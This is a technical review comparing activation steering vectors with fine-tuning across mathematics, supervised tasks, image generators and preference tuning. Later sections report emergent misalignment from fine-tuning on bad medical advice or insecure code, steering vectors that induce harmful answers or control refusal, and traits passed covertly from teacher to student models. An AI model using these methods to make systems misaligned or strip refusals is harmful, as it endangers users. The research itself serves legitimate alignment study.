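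Adding a fixed vector *v* at the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it after the block, because adding *v* to one term of a sum adds it to the total. The position matters when the shift depends on the activation. An edit at the MLP's output can depend only on what the MLP computed, whereas an edit after the block can depend on everything in the residual stream. If the MLP always outputs zero, for example, an edit at its output can only add a fixed vector.

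Steering after the block still can't do everything that fine-tuning can. If the residual stream is a single number *x*, and the MLP outputs *x* when it is positive and zero otherwise, the block adds the two and outputs 2 for *x* = 1 and −1 for *x* = −1. Fine-tuning the down-projection rescales only the MLP's part, so it can change the 2 but not the −1. Multiplying the block's output by a constant changes both numbers by the same factor, and a fixed vector adds the same amount to both. This is why Adila and colleagues also train weight changes and activation edits together.

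The derivation is local because it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. It also doesn't show that a fixed vector can match fine-tuning, since the shift that does so contains *h*, *g*, *u* and *m*, which all vary from token to token. The edits that come closest to full fine-tuning in the paper's benchmarks are mostly functions of the activation.

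Kunda and colleagues tested how much is lost by making both simplifications at once. They trained rank-8 LoRAs to make models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language, and then converted the LoRAs into fixed vectors at every layer. On Qwen 2.5 VL 3B, the vectors produced the intended styles 76.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the LoRAs. On Mistral 7B the figures were 32.6% and 76.7%, and on Gemma 4 E2B they were 33.7% and 68.5%. With the vectors, Mistral and Gemma produced the analogies only 0.3% of the time. These results combine the error from ignoring larger changes with the error from averaging over inputs, so it's unclear which was responsible.

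### Fine-tuning attention

An attention head uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token takes from every other token. The value and output matrices determine what it takes and how that information enters the residual stream. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* compares rank-1 changes to these matrices in linear attention, a simplified form in which the relevance of token *j* to token *i* is just the product of a query and a key, *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ. A head then adds to token *i* the sum, over all tokens *j* that it can attend to, of

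(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) *W*_o*W*_v*h*ⱼ.

Suppose a rank-1 LoRA adds *ba*ᵀ to the value matrix *W*_v. The shift at token *i* is then *W*_o*b* multiplied by the sum over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)(*a*ᵀ*h*ⱼ), which is a single number that depends on the text. The shift is therefore always along *W*_o*b*. If the LoRA adds *ba*ᵀ to the output matrix *W*_o instead, the shift is always along *b*.

If the LoRA adds *ba*ᵀ to the query matrix instead, the shift is (*a*ᵀ*h*ᵢ) multiplied by the sum over tokens *j* of (*b* · *k*ⱼ) *W*_o*W*_v*h*ⱼ. This mixes information from the other tokens, so its direction depends on them. In "Anna put the keys in her bag", the change might make the model move less information about Anna, and more about the keys, to the position of "her". In a sentence without keys, the same weight change would add something else.

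*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that changes to the value or output matrix keep all the shifts on one line, whatever the data, while shifts from query and key changes depend on the context. In its experiments, query and key changes also had to be larger to affect behaviour as much. But when all four matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effect didn't simply add to that of the value and output changes.

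The proof covers the direction of the shift but not its size, so even a change to the value or output matrix may have a low constant share. It also applies to a simplified attention layer. In a full model, later layers process the shift together with the rest of the stream, so shifts that start on one line may not stay on it. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this dependence on context by training low-rank changes to all four matrices instead of a fixed vector. A fixed vector can also affect attention, because it enters the queries and keys of later layers.

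### What happens as the strength grows

One can adjust the strength of a weight change, like that of a vector, by multiplying Δ*W* by a number α, which makes the shift αΔ*W* *h*. Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility as the strength grew and found curves of similar shape for vectors and weight changes. Both scores use pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Utility measures how much probability the two answers have together compared with all other text, so it falls when the model starts to produce nonsense.

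They attribute the levelling off of preference and the decline in utility to training, which confines activations to a limited region, and to later layers, which work less and less reliably as steering pushes an activation out of that region. A formula based on this idea fitted the preference curves closely, with an *R*² (the share of the variation it accounts for) above 0.95 in most cases and 0.83 in the worst. But the formula has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit to a smooth curve is weak support for the explanation.

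Rescaling may explain part of the pattern more simply. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so later layers receive a vector proportional to (*h* + α*v*)/‖*h* + α*v*‖. Suppose *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. At α = 1, rescaling makes almost no difference, and the contribution from *v* grows in proportion to α. At α = 50, the contribution from *h* is only about 20% of the rescaled length. Raising α further adds little to the contribution from *v*, which would flatten the preference curve. It also weakens the information from the prompt, which would make the text less coherent.

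The same arithmetic applies if Δ*W* *h* replaces *v*. As α grows, each activation moves along a straight line, though for a weight change the line's direction may differ between inputs. Vectors and weight changes could therefore produce curves of the same shape even if the weight change's effect had no component common to all inputs.

The usual way to choose a good strength α is to train the vector *v*, then generate hundreds of answers at different strengths to find the best one. Bao and colleagues train α and *v* together instead. With suitable learning rates, this removes the need for the search, but it doesn't widen the range of possible shifts, since only the product α*v* matters. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, joint training combined with adding the vector only to prompt tokens also gave better results than steering the whole text.

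## How closely trained vectors match the gains of fine-tuning

Adding a fixed vector can change a model in far fewer ways than updating its weights, but a given task may not need the changes that a vector can't make. Researchers have tested whether a vector is enough in mathematics, question answering and image generation, mostly by comparing the scores of models trained each way.

### Mathematical reasoning

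In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made answers like the correct ones more likely. A program counted an answer as correct only if the right result was inside a "boxed" command, which is typesetting code that marks a final answer. Sinii and colleagues added one vector to the residual stream after each layer, used the same vector at every token, and trained nothing else. In Llama 3.1 8B, this meant training 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in total, while eight billion weights stayed frozen.

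They trained either on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or on MATH, which consists of harder competition problems. For comparison, they also trained a rank-4 LoRA and all of the model's weights. These are the percentages of correct answers after training and testing on GSM8K:

| Model | Base | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | Full tuning | Recovered share, vectors | Recovered share, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
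| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 78.91 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 86.49 | 88% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 76.49 | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 87.22 | 100% | 91% |

In training and testing on MATH, the vectors' recovered share ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 8B to 116% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 51.39 with vectors and 44.48 after full tuning. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters protects against overfitting. But rank-4 LoRA scored higher still, at 53.68. The researchers also tried only a narrow range of training settings, so they may not have found good ones for full tuning, which would make the vectors look better by comparison.

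There were 16 comparisons, covering two training sets, two test sets and four models. The vectors scored 1.0 to 6.9 points below full fine-tuning in ten of them and above it in five. Three of those five involved training on the easy problems and testing on the hard ones. The shortfall was most consistent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 4.2 to 6.6 points in all four comparisons. With LoRA, that model scored 0.7 to 1.6 points below full fine-tuning.

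Sinii and colleagues conclude that LoRA's finer control over what enters the residual stream closes the gap. That may be right, but LoRA had other advantages. Even when applied to only one square matrix per layer, a rank-4 LoRA has eight times as many trainable parameters as one vector per layer, and it acts inside the layer instead of after it.

### Format, decoding and reasoning

Qwen2.5-1.5B's score of 0.63% may understate how many grade-school problems it can solve. It is a base model, which has learned to continue text, and it got no credit for a right answer outside the required box. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.08%, while its instruction-tuned version scored 66.03%. Much of the gain from training therefore probably comes from answering in the required format.

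Gains from format affect the recovered share, because a vector that only fixed the format would still count as recovering part of the gain. Suppose 50 of the 78 points that full tuning added to Qwen2.5-1.5B came from format, and the vectors also gained all 50. They would then have recovered 23 of the other 28 points, or 82% instead of 94%.

A follow-up by members of the same group, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, allows a better estimate. The researchers trained vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and averaged the scores over six mathematics tests. They measured each model in two ways, sampling the next token according to its probability or always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

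| | Score, sampled | Recovered share | Score, greedy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 0% | 24.8 | 0% |
| Last-layer vector only | 29.4 | 51% | 38.7 | 66% |
| Best single-layer vector | 40.1 | 87% | 43.9 | 90% |
| One vector per layer | 42.9 | 97% | 42.6 | 84% |
| Full tuning | 43.8 | 100% | 46.0 | 100% |

Without any training, greedy decoding raises the base model's score from 14.3 to 24.8 by making its output less erratic. That increase is more than a third of what full tuning adds under sampling. In Llama, greedy decoding accounts for two-thirds of the gain, or 9.8 of 14.7 points. When all the models use greedy decoding, one vector per layer recovers 84% of Qwen's gain instead of 97%, although most of the remaining gap comes from the three smallest tests.

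At almost any layer of Qwen, a single vector recovers at least 70% of the gain under sampling. The best vector in the table was chosen from 28 by test score, so its share is slightly overstated. The exceptions are the last layer and a pair of adjacent layers where the score reached only about 21. The researchers traced the pair's low scores to the rescaling at the start of the next layer. When they trained a vector just after that step, most of the loss disappeared. A vector's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that no vector would work.

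The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no layer comes after it, so it can only make some next tokens more likely and others less. In Qwen it mainly raises the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. The vector is also added at every later token but has less effect there, presumably because the model's next-token probabilities are more concentrated. To test the effect of the first word, the researchers put "To" at the end of the prompt and ran the base model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with either kind of decoding, about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. Under greedy decoding, this is about half of the gain from full tuning.

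The result for Llama is weaker. Its last-layer vector makes "Step" more likely, and under sampling it recovers only 20% of the gain from fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, the word "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs the rest of the answer.

The gain from "To" comes from more than format. An answer that begins "To find the total, we first" is more likely to work through the problem than one that begins with a number, so the word brings out a way of answering that the model already has. "To" doesn't account for about ten points of Qwen's improvement under greedy decoding, and these are harder to explain. At the next-to-last layer, the vector makes "calculations" more likely where the model would have written "solution", and it raises the probability of line breaks and comments in Python code. The researchers think this may keep the model from finishing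 too early. Vectors in the middle layers produce the largest gains, and nobody has yet worked out how.

### Supervised tasks

Adila and colleagues trained on worked examples instead of rewards. Their six benchmarks cover reading comprehension (BoolQ), filling a blank with one of two options (Winogrande), science questions (ARC), mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA) and nested list operations (ListOps). They report accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full tuning on average. That figure belongs to linear rank-8 edits after every layer, which depend on the input. They also trained one fixed vector per layer at the same places. For the three smaller of their four models, the average differences from full tuning, in points, were:

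| Model | Fixed vectors | Rank-1 edits | Rank-8 edits | ReFT, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −6.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −10.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −4.7 | +0.8 |

On the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vectors were 1.7 points behind full tuning and LoRA was 0.1 ahead.

Fixed vectors did worst on ListOps, where the model must evaluate nested expressions, such as the largest of several numbers, some of which are themselves the results of smaller expressions. Qwen 3 4B scored 77.1 after full tuning and 65.3 with fixed vectors, a loss of 11.8 points. A rank-1 edit, which can vary only in strength, lost 13.5 points, while a rank-8 edit lost 3.1. Tuning Qwen for this task seems to require several directions, mixed differently for different inputs. This also depends on the model, since Llama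 3.2 1B lost only 1.6 points with fixed vectors on the same task.

ReFT's poor results are surprising, since at equal rank it can express the same linear edits as the method of Adila and colleagues. But they applied their own edits at every token and applied ReFT only at selected prompt tokens. On tasks with long expressions, this difference could matter more than the form of the edit.

The share of fine-tuning's gain that the vectors recover can't be calculated for any of these tasks because the comparison leaves out the untuned models. On Winogrande, for example, Gemma scored 51.4% with both full tuning and fixed vectors. Guessing would score about 50% because each question has two options, so probably neither method taught Gemma much.

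Adila and colleagues also tested instruction tuning, but did not include a fixed vector in the comparison. They measured how often a judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. The rate was 11.5% after full fine-tuning, 11.0% with a linear rank-16 edit and 11.3% with a nonlinear one. The standard errors were about half a percentage point, so the three rates are statistically indistinguishable.

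In a reinforcement-learning test on GSM8K, a small DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 10.2% to 84.3% with a linear rank-8 edit and to 81.5% with LoRA. The test did not include full fine-tuning for comparison, and format may again account for part of the gain.

### Image and video generators

The closest match so far comes from *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in steps, predicting at each step how the picture should change. The researchers took eight public generators that others had tuned by reinforcement learning and fitted vectors to match each one's predictions, without using the rewards.

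The table compares the share of the reward gain recovered by the fitted vectors with the share recovered by adding the average activation shift.

| Generator | What the tuning rewarded | Average shift | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference, with no penalty for drifting from the base model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
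| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct text in the image | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | The requested objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference, by another measure | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference and other video scores | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Solving visual puzzles by fixed rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

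Averaging did worst for text and arrangement, where success depends on what the prompt asks for. For text, the test with the average direction removed showed that nearly all of the fitted vectors' effect came from other directions. Fitting adjusts every vector according to its effect on the final prediction, whereas an average also includes shifts that don't affect the reward. The fitted vectors aren't unique. For text, a fit that started from zero and one that started from the average shift gained nearly the same reward, but the cosine similarity between their vectors was only 0.33.

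Each block of the network has separate vectors for image and text tokens and for early and late steps, but these are the same for every prompt, every image and every token of the same type. Many generators also run twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and each run has its own vectors. Stable Diffusion has 188 vectors in total, containing 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained by reinforcement learning. With the same vectors in both runs and at all steps, they recovered 81% of fine-tuning's gain in human preference, down from 91%.

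They also tested whether letting the change depend on the input would have helped. They fitted a LoRA with exactly as many parameters as the vectors, which makes this a fairer test than the one with rank-4 LoRA in mathematics. The LoRA did not do detectably better than the vectors in any of seven comparisons, and on Wan2.1 it did much worse, recovering 69.7% of the gain. A LoRA with 65 times as many parameters came closer to the tuned model on human preference, gaining 1.57 points of a possible 1.61, compared with 1.47 for the vectors.

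In a test where the fitted vectors raised the preference score by 1.4 points, random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7. Vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning, without reference to a tuned model, reached 103.6% of the tuned model's gain on the human preference reward and 104.6% on the text reward. The fitted vectors therefore fell short on these two rewards because of the fitting, not because of any limit on what fixed vectors can do.

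The vectors also seem to match fine-tuning in more than the reward. Tuning for human preference made the images less colourful and less varied. Colour variation fell to 55.0% of the base model's level in the tuned model and to 54.2% with the vectors. The variety of images for a single prompt fell to 51.7% and 52.2%, respectively. The match isn't complete, though. For human preference, the vectors removed 88% of the squared difference between the base and tuned models' predictions, but for text they removed only 69%.

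The video results come from two models because only two of the six the researchers checked had clearly improved on the relevant reward.

The vectors failed most clearly when fine-tuning had taught the generator a new subject from example pictures. The researchers created six fictional people and trained a LoRA on ten images of each. Vectors fitted to these LoRAs recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial likeness, while a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors recovered 81% to 91%. With the vectors, the generator could get the general look right but produce someone else's face. For public LoRAs of toys and characters, the vectors missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

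### Whether vectors only bring out existing abilities

Sinii and colleagues see their results as support for the common view that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning skills the base model already has. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* proposes a similar hypothesis for image generators. The argument is that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains, so if vectors do about as well as full tuning, full tuning didn't need to create anything new.

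Sinii and colleagues call the premise about amplification a working assumption, and it is a weak one. Suppose a unit in an MLP has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *c* if this is positive and zero otherwise. With *c* = −0.5, the unit responds when at least one input is 1, but with *c* = −1.5, it responds only when both are. Changing the constant therefore changes the function the unit computes, even though the weights stay the same. Adding a vector to the residual stream shifts the constants of thousands of such units at once.

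If we say the unit could always compute "both" and only lacked the right constant, then a network "already contains" whatever some vector can make it do. That makes the premise true by definition, so we can't use it to decide whether reinforcement learning creates abilities in the ordinary sense.

Vectors can also supply information that a model lacks. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors that made GPT-2 produce particular sentences, and Wang and colleagues trained vectors that linked a codename to a real city. Similarly, the image generator can't have known the fictional people's faces, yet the vectors recovered most of the gain in likeness. When a model can already produce a huge range of things, picking the right one is hard to distinguish from learning it, and the vectors may only have picked faces that the generator could already draw.

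The vectors' small size limits what they can add. At 16 bits per number, the vectors for Llama 3.1 8B take up about 262 kilobytes, roughly as much as the text of a short novel. They couldn't store a large body of mathematical facts, but a new procedure might need much less space.

Matching full tuning's score with vectors doesn't show that full tuning works the same way, because it may reach that score differently. The study that steered image generators explicitly does not claim that the tuned models need the vectors to reach their gains. On MATH, trained vectors recovered only 80% of Llama 3.1 8B's gain from full tuning, and a new ability could account for some of the rest.

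There is better evidence that tuning brings out existing abilities, and it doesn't depend on the premise. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 10 to 11 points when its answer followed the word "To". In the image experiments, the researchers picked prompts on which the base model had failed from three starting noises. From a fourth, it succeeded 14.9% of the time, so it could already do the task, though unreliably. Tuning raised this success rate by 64 points.

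Vectors also sometimes transfer between related models, though not dependably. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse.

Another reason to expect reinforcement learning to rely on existing abilities is that it learns from the model's own attempts. If only correct answers are rewarded, it has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds. Training on pictures of a new person doesn't require the model to succeed first, and there the vectors did worse than a LoRA of the same size. Over many rounds, though, reinforcement learning could still turn rare partial skills into an ability the base model never showed. A sharper test would use problems that the base model fails in a thousand attempts each. If it regularly solved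 them with trained vectors, that would be strong evidence that the vectors do more than bring out existing abilities.

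## Whether fine-tuning itself adds a fixed vector

Suppose that a trained vector makes a base model gamble exactly as often as a version fine-tuned to take risks. It is tempting to conclude that the fine-tuning added this vector. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Adding the vector to the base model reproduces the behaviour.
2. Whatever reproduces a behaviour is also how fine-tuning produced it.
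3. So fine-tuning added the vector.

The second premise is false. Telling the model in the prompt to take risks may also reproduce the behaviour, but fine-tuning doesn't change the prompt. If two vectors with unrelated directions each reproduce the behaviour, the premise also leads to a contradiction, because it implies both that fine-tuning added only the first vector and that it added only the second.

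A more careful argument treats the vector's success as evidence. If fine-tuning added a fixed vector, training a steering vector will nearly always find one that works. But a vector may also work when fine-tuning did something else. Suppose the chances of success are 95% and 60%, and the two explanations start out equally likely. Success then raises the probability that fine-tuning added a vector from 50% to only 61%, while failure lowers it to 11%. The 60% is invented, but the true figure isn't zero. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports that in the image generator tuned to render text, fitted vectors recovered far more of the gain than the average activation shift did.

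The fine-tuned model's own activation shifts give better evidence if they are measured at the output of the component whose weights training changed. A fixed added vector is easiest to recognise there, because later layers respond to it differently at different tokens. If training changed every layer, each layer's shift combines the effect of its own changed weights with its response to the changes in earlier layers.

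### A LoRA that used one of its 64 directions

Wang and colleagues avoided this complication by training a LoRA on a single matrix of Gemma 3 12B, the MLP's down-projection at one layer. The LoRA had rank 64, so its additions could have varied within a 64-dimensional space. The best layer was 22 for risk-taking, 2 for a function that computes 3*x* + 2, and 15 for a codename that stood for Tokyo. Training one layer worked as well as training all of them for risk-taking, and better for functions and cities, since models with a LoRA on every layer could hardly answer any questions about what the codename stood for. The cleanest measurements therefore come from fine-tunes that are simpler than usual and sometimes behave differently.

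They compared the vectors that the LoRA added at the last 20 tokens of one training example and the last 20 tokens of the passage about Trafalgar. They left out early tokens because the additions there were sometimes much larger. The absolute value of the cosine similarity was close to 1 for nearly all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, including pairs that combined a training token with a Trafalgar token. For random vectors in a 64-dimensional space, it would average about 0.1. The LoRA therefore added nearly the same direction, apart from sign, at almost all of these tokens, although training could have produced many different directions.

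However, cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value also ignores sign. Suppose the additions at three tokens are 3*u*, 0.1*u* and −*u*. Every pair has an absolute cosine of 1, yet the average addition is 0.7*u* and the constant share is only 15%. Wang and colleagues hint at this when they write that the LoRA has learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction". Their cosines show that a rank-64 LoRA came to act like a rank-1 LoRA, but not that it adds the same multiple of that direction at every token.

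Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the multiplier. They extracted a fixed vector from the LoRA in two ways. They either rescaled the 20 additions from the training example to length one and averaged them, or took the additions' first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. In both cases they set the vector's length to the average extent of the LoRA's additions along its direction. On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA at early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well overall.

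The additions probably had mostly the same sign, at least on that example, because the averages would have largely cancelled out if half of them had pointed the opposite way. Adding the vector at a fixed strength also seems to reproduce much of fine-tuning's effect. The shortfall might come from variation in strength, from small components in other directions, or from estimating the vector on 20 tokens of one text.

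Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the LoRA on every task except one with a trigger phrase. This supports the argument's first premise, that a vector can reproduce the behaviour. However, the vectors were added only at the last token before the answer, or only at the codename, while the LoRA acted on every token. Choosing the position helped the vectors because it already made the intervention depend on the input.

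Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Even a LoRA that added the same vector to every MLP output would therefore shift the residual stream by varying amounts. The vector would make up a larger share of the rescaled output when the original output had a small norm.

Wang and colleagues offer a "fuzzy hypothesis" about why the LoRA and the trained vector both work. They suggest that the base model already represents the concept, such as risk or London, and that other parts of the model use that representation for many tasks. On this view, both kinds of training find the representation and push activations towards it. However, the codename vectors resembled neither one another nor the contrast vector. They should have been similar if the representation were a single direction, so the hypothesis can be right only if many directions lead to the same representation.

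### How different vectors can have the same effect

A clearer example comes from emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical advice, using a rank-32 LoRA on every matrix in every layer. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 18.8% of a set of general questions. They computed a contrast vector at each layer from this model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding one of these vectors at a single middle layer of the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

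They also caused emergent misalignment with a much smaller fine-tune, a single rank-1 LoRA on one MLP down-projection. This LoRA learned one direction, its column *b*, which had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the contrast vector at the same layer. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude, so *b* and the contrast vector were almost unrelated.

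But the vectors' effects became more alike in later layers. When the researchers added each vector to the original model and compared the resulting changes in later activations, the cosine similarity reached 0.42, much higher than for random vectors. Two explanations are possible, and both may apply.

One possible explanation is that the vectors share a small part that produces their effect. Suppose each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a common part of length 0.2 and a remainder of length 0.98, with the remainders perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The cosine between any two of them is then 0.2², or 0.04. If later layers keep the common part and shrink the remainders to a quarter of their length, the cosine rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06), or 0.40. Removing the contrast direction from *b* reduced misalignment by 30%, which is consistent with a partial overlap.

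The other explanation is that the vectors produce the same effect through different mechanisms. Suppose that one MLP unit responds when the first coordinate exceeds 0.8, another responds when the second does, and both write the same output to the residual stream. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each trigger one of the units and produce that output, but they are perpendicular, so they have no common part to look for. Averaging them wouldn't give a cleaner vector either, because (0.5, 0.5) triggers neither unit.

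In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced such routes for vectors that control whether a model refuses a request. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared a contrast vector with two trained vectors, one from ordinary next-token training and one from training on pairs of answers, each pair containing a refusal and a compliant answer. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

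For each vector, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the steering effect. They then kept only the most important connections and reset all others to the values they have without steering. Keeping about a tenth was enough to preserve 85% of the effect on the model's next-token scores. The vectors seem to work largely through the same connections, since those found for one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large preserved less than 10%.

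Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the three methods agreed on some of the entries that mattered. For refusal, this suggests that the vectors share an effective part rather than working by separate routes. Venkatesh and Kurapath report a similar result for traits such as politeness, where adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to a steering vector barely changed the text. But this is a weak test if the steering vector is much longer than one.

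This makes the direct comparison of vectors less informative than it looks. A trained vector and the shift that fine-tuning causes may act through the same connections even if their cosine similarity is low. Comparing their effects several layers later would be a better test. Cheng and colleagues compared steering vectors with each other, and the same tracing could be done with a fine-tuned model's shift in place of one vector.

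### Where the steered and fine-tuned models differ

A model-difference vector should come closest to what fine-tuning added, because it is the average of the actual shifts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues) tests such a vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Adding it to the original model produced harmful answers on many subjects unrelated to code. A vector from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so averaging shifts does not by itself cause the harmful answers.

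But the steered model didn't behave exactly like the fine-tuned one. Its rate of harmful answers was usually higher, and those answers were distributed differently across the categories of harm. They also contained less of the irrelevant code that the fine-tuned model sometimes inserted into its answers. The steered model complied with some requests that the fine-tuned model refused.

The steered model resembles the fine-tuned one but does not fully reproduce its behavior. The difference in rate is weak evidence about mechanism, because it depends on the steering strength the researchers chose. The stray code is stronger evidence, since it suggests that fine-tuning also taught the model something about writing code, which the average shift preserved less well than the general tendency to harm.

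The group working on Qwen found direct signs of such a mixture in a version they trained with nine rank-1 LoRAs. If these had acted as fixed vectors, their multipliers would have been the same whatever the model was writing. Instead, simple classifiers that used only the nine multipliers could distinguish medical from non-medical answers, and aligned from misaligned ones, with more than 60% accuracy. The best result was 69%, for telling misaligned medical answers from aligned ones. Two LoRAs appeared to specialise in bad medical advice and six in misalignment generally. Accuracies this modest are compatible with a large constant part, but the multipliers did vary with the subject.

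Training on bad medical advice pushes a model towards misalignment in general, although a narrower push would also fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a direction for the narrow behaviour also exists, and that the model learns it if training penalises changes to its output probabilities (a KL divergence loss). Without the penalty, fine-tunes on different harmful datasets converge on the same general direction, which achieves a lower training loss and withstands disturbances better. The vector that a fine-tune resembles therefore depends on the training objective as well as the examples.

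### When a fixed vector is the right answer

In most fine-tunes, nobody knows in advance whether adding a vector would be the best solution. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues) describes an experiment in which it is known to be the best. The researchers steered a teacher model with a fixed vector, had it write number sequences and other text, and fine-tuned an unsteered copy of the model, the student, on that output. The student could imitate the teacher perfectly by learning to add the same vector.

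With a rank-8 LoRA, students did move in that direction. The student's activation changes resembled those of the steered teacher more than those of a teacher steered with another vector, even when the teacher's vector was random and gave the teacher no recognisable trait. In a related experiment, the teacher had a system prompt such as "You love cats" instead of a vector. The student's average activation shift gradually aligned with the shift that the prompt caused in the teacher. For a student trained on an unprompted teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity with that shift stayed at about 0.1.

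The result depended on the training method. When training changed all the weights instead of a LoRA, the alignment was weaker and less consistent, and the students didn't pick up the teacher's preference. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. Adam, the usual choice, scales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent doesn't, and students trained with it reached a similarly low loss but didn't acquire the preference. The researchers attribute this failure to a small number of LoRA weights whose very large gradients drowned out a weak but consistent signal along the teacher's vector. So even when adding a fixed vector would be a perfect solution, fine-tuning may find another one that fits the training data about as well.

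These cosines compare average shifts, so they don't measure how similar the individual shifts are. Adding the student's average shift to the original Qwen model made it favour cats, but less strongly than the fine-tuned student did, so the average shift didn't capture the full effect of fine-tuning.

### Preference tuning as steering

The broadest claim about mechanism concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training models to be helpful and harmless. Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference. Its loss is

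−log σ(β[log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*) − Δ₀]),

where π gives the probabilities of the model in training, Δ₀ is the same difference of logarithms for the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training mostly adds a vector, and that it teaches models to behave as if they held certain values without believing in them.

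They begin with the last step of the network. If each answer is a single token, its score is the dot product of the final activation *h* and that token's row *e* in the unembedding matrix. The logarithm of its probability is this score minus log *Z*, where *Z* is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Both answers follow the same prompt, so log *Z* cancels:

log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*) = *h* · (*e*⁺ − *e*⁻).

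Moving *h* along *e*⁺ − *e*⁻ therefore widens the gap fastest. If the preferred answer starts with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure", this is the direction from "Sure" to "Sorry", whatever the prompt.

The identity is correct, but as *MetaSteer* points out, it gives a common direction only if the pair of tokens stays the same. In another example, the preferred token may be "Paris" rather than "Lyon", which gives an unrelated direction. The identity is also exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, with different activations and different values of *Z*, so the terms no longer cancel. Training on a dataset made up entirely of refusals might push in one direction at the first token of every answer, but there is no obvious reason why training on a dataset covering every kind of helpfulness would.

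There is a more basic gap in the derivation. DPO doesn't move *h* directly. It changes weights, and the same weights serve every prompt. To first order, a step of plain gradient descent changes the final activation on a prompt *x* by a sum of terms of the form

*w*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)(*e*ᵢ⁺ − *e*ᵢ⁻),

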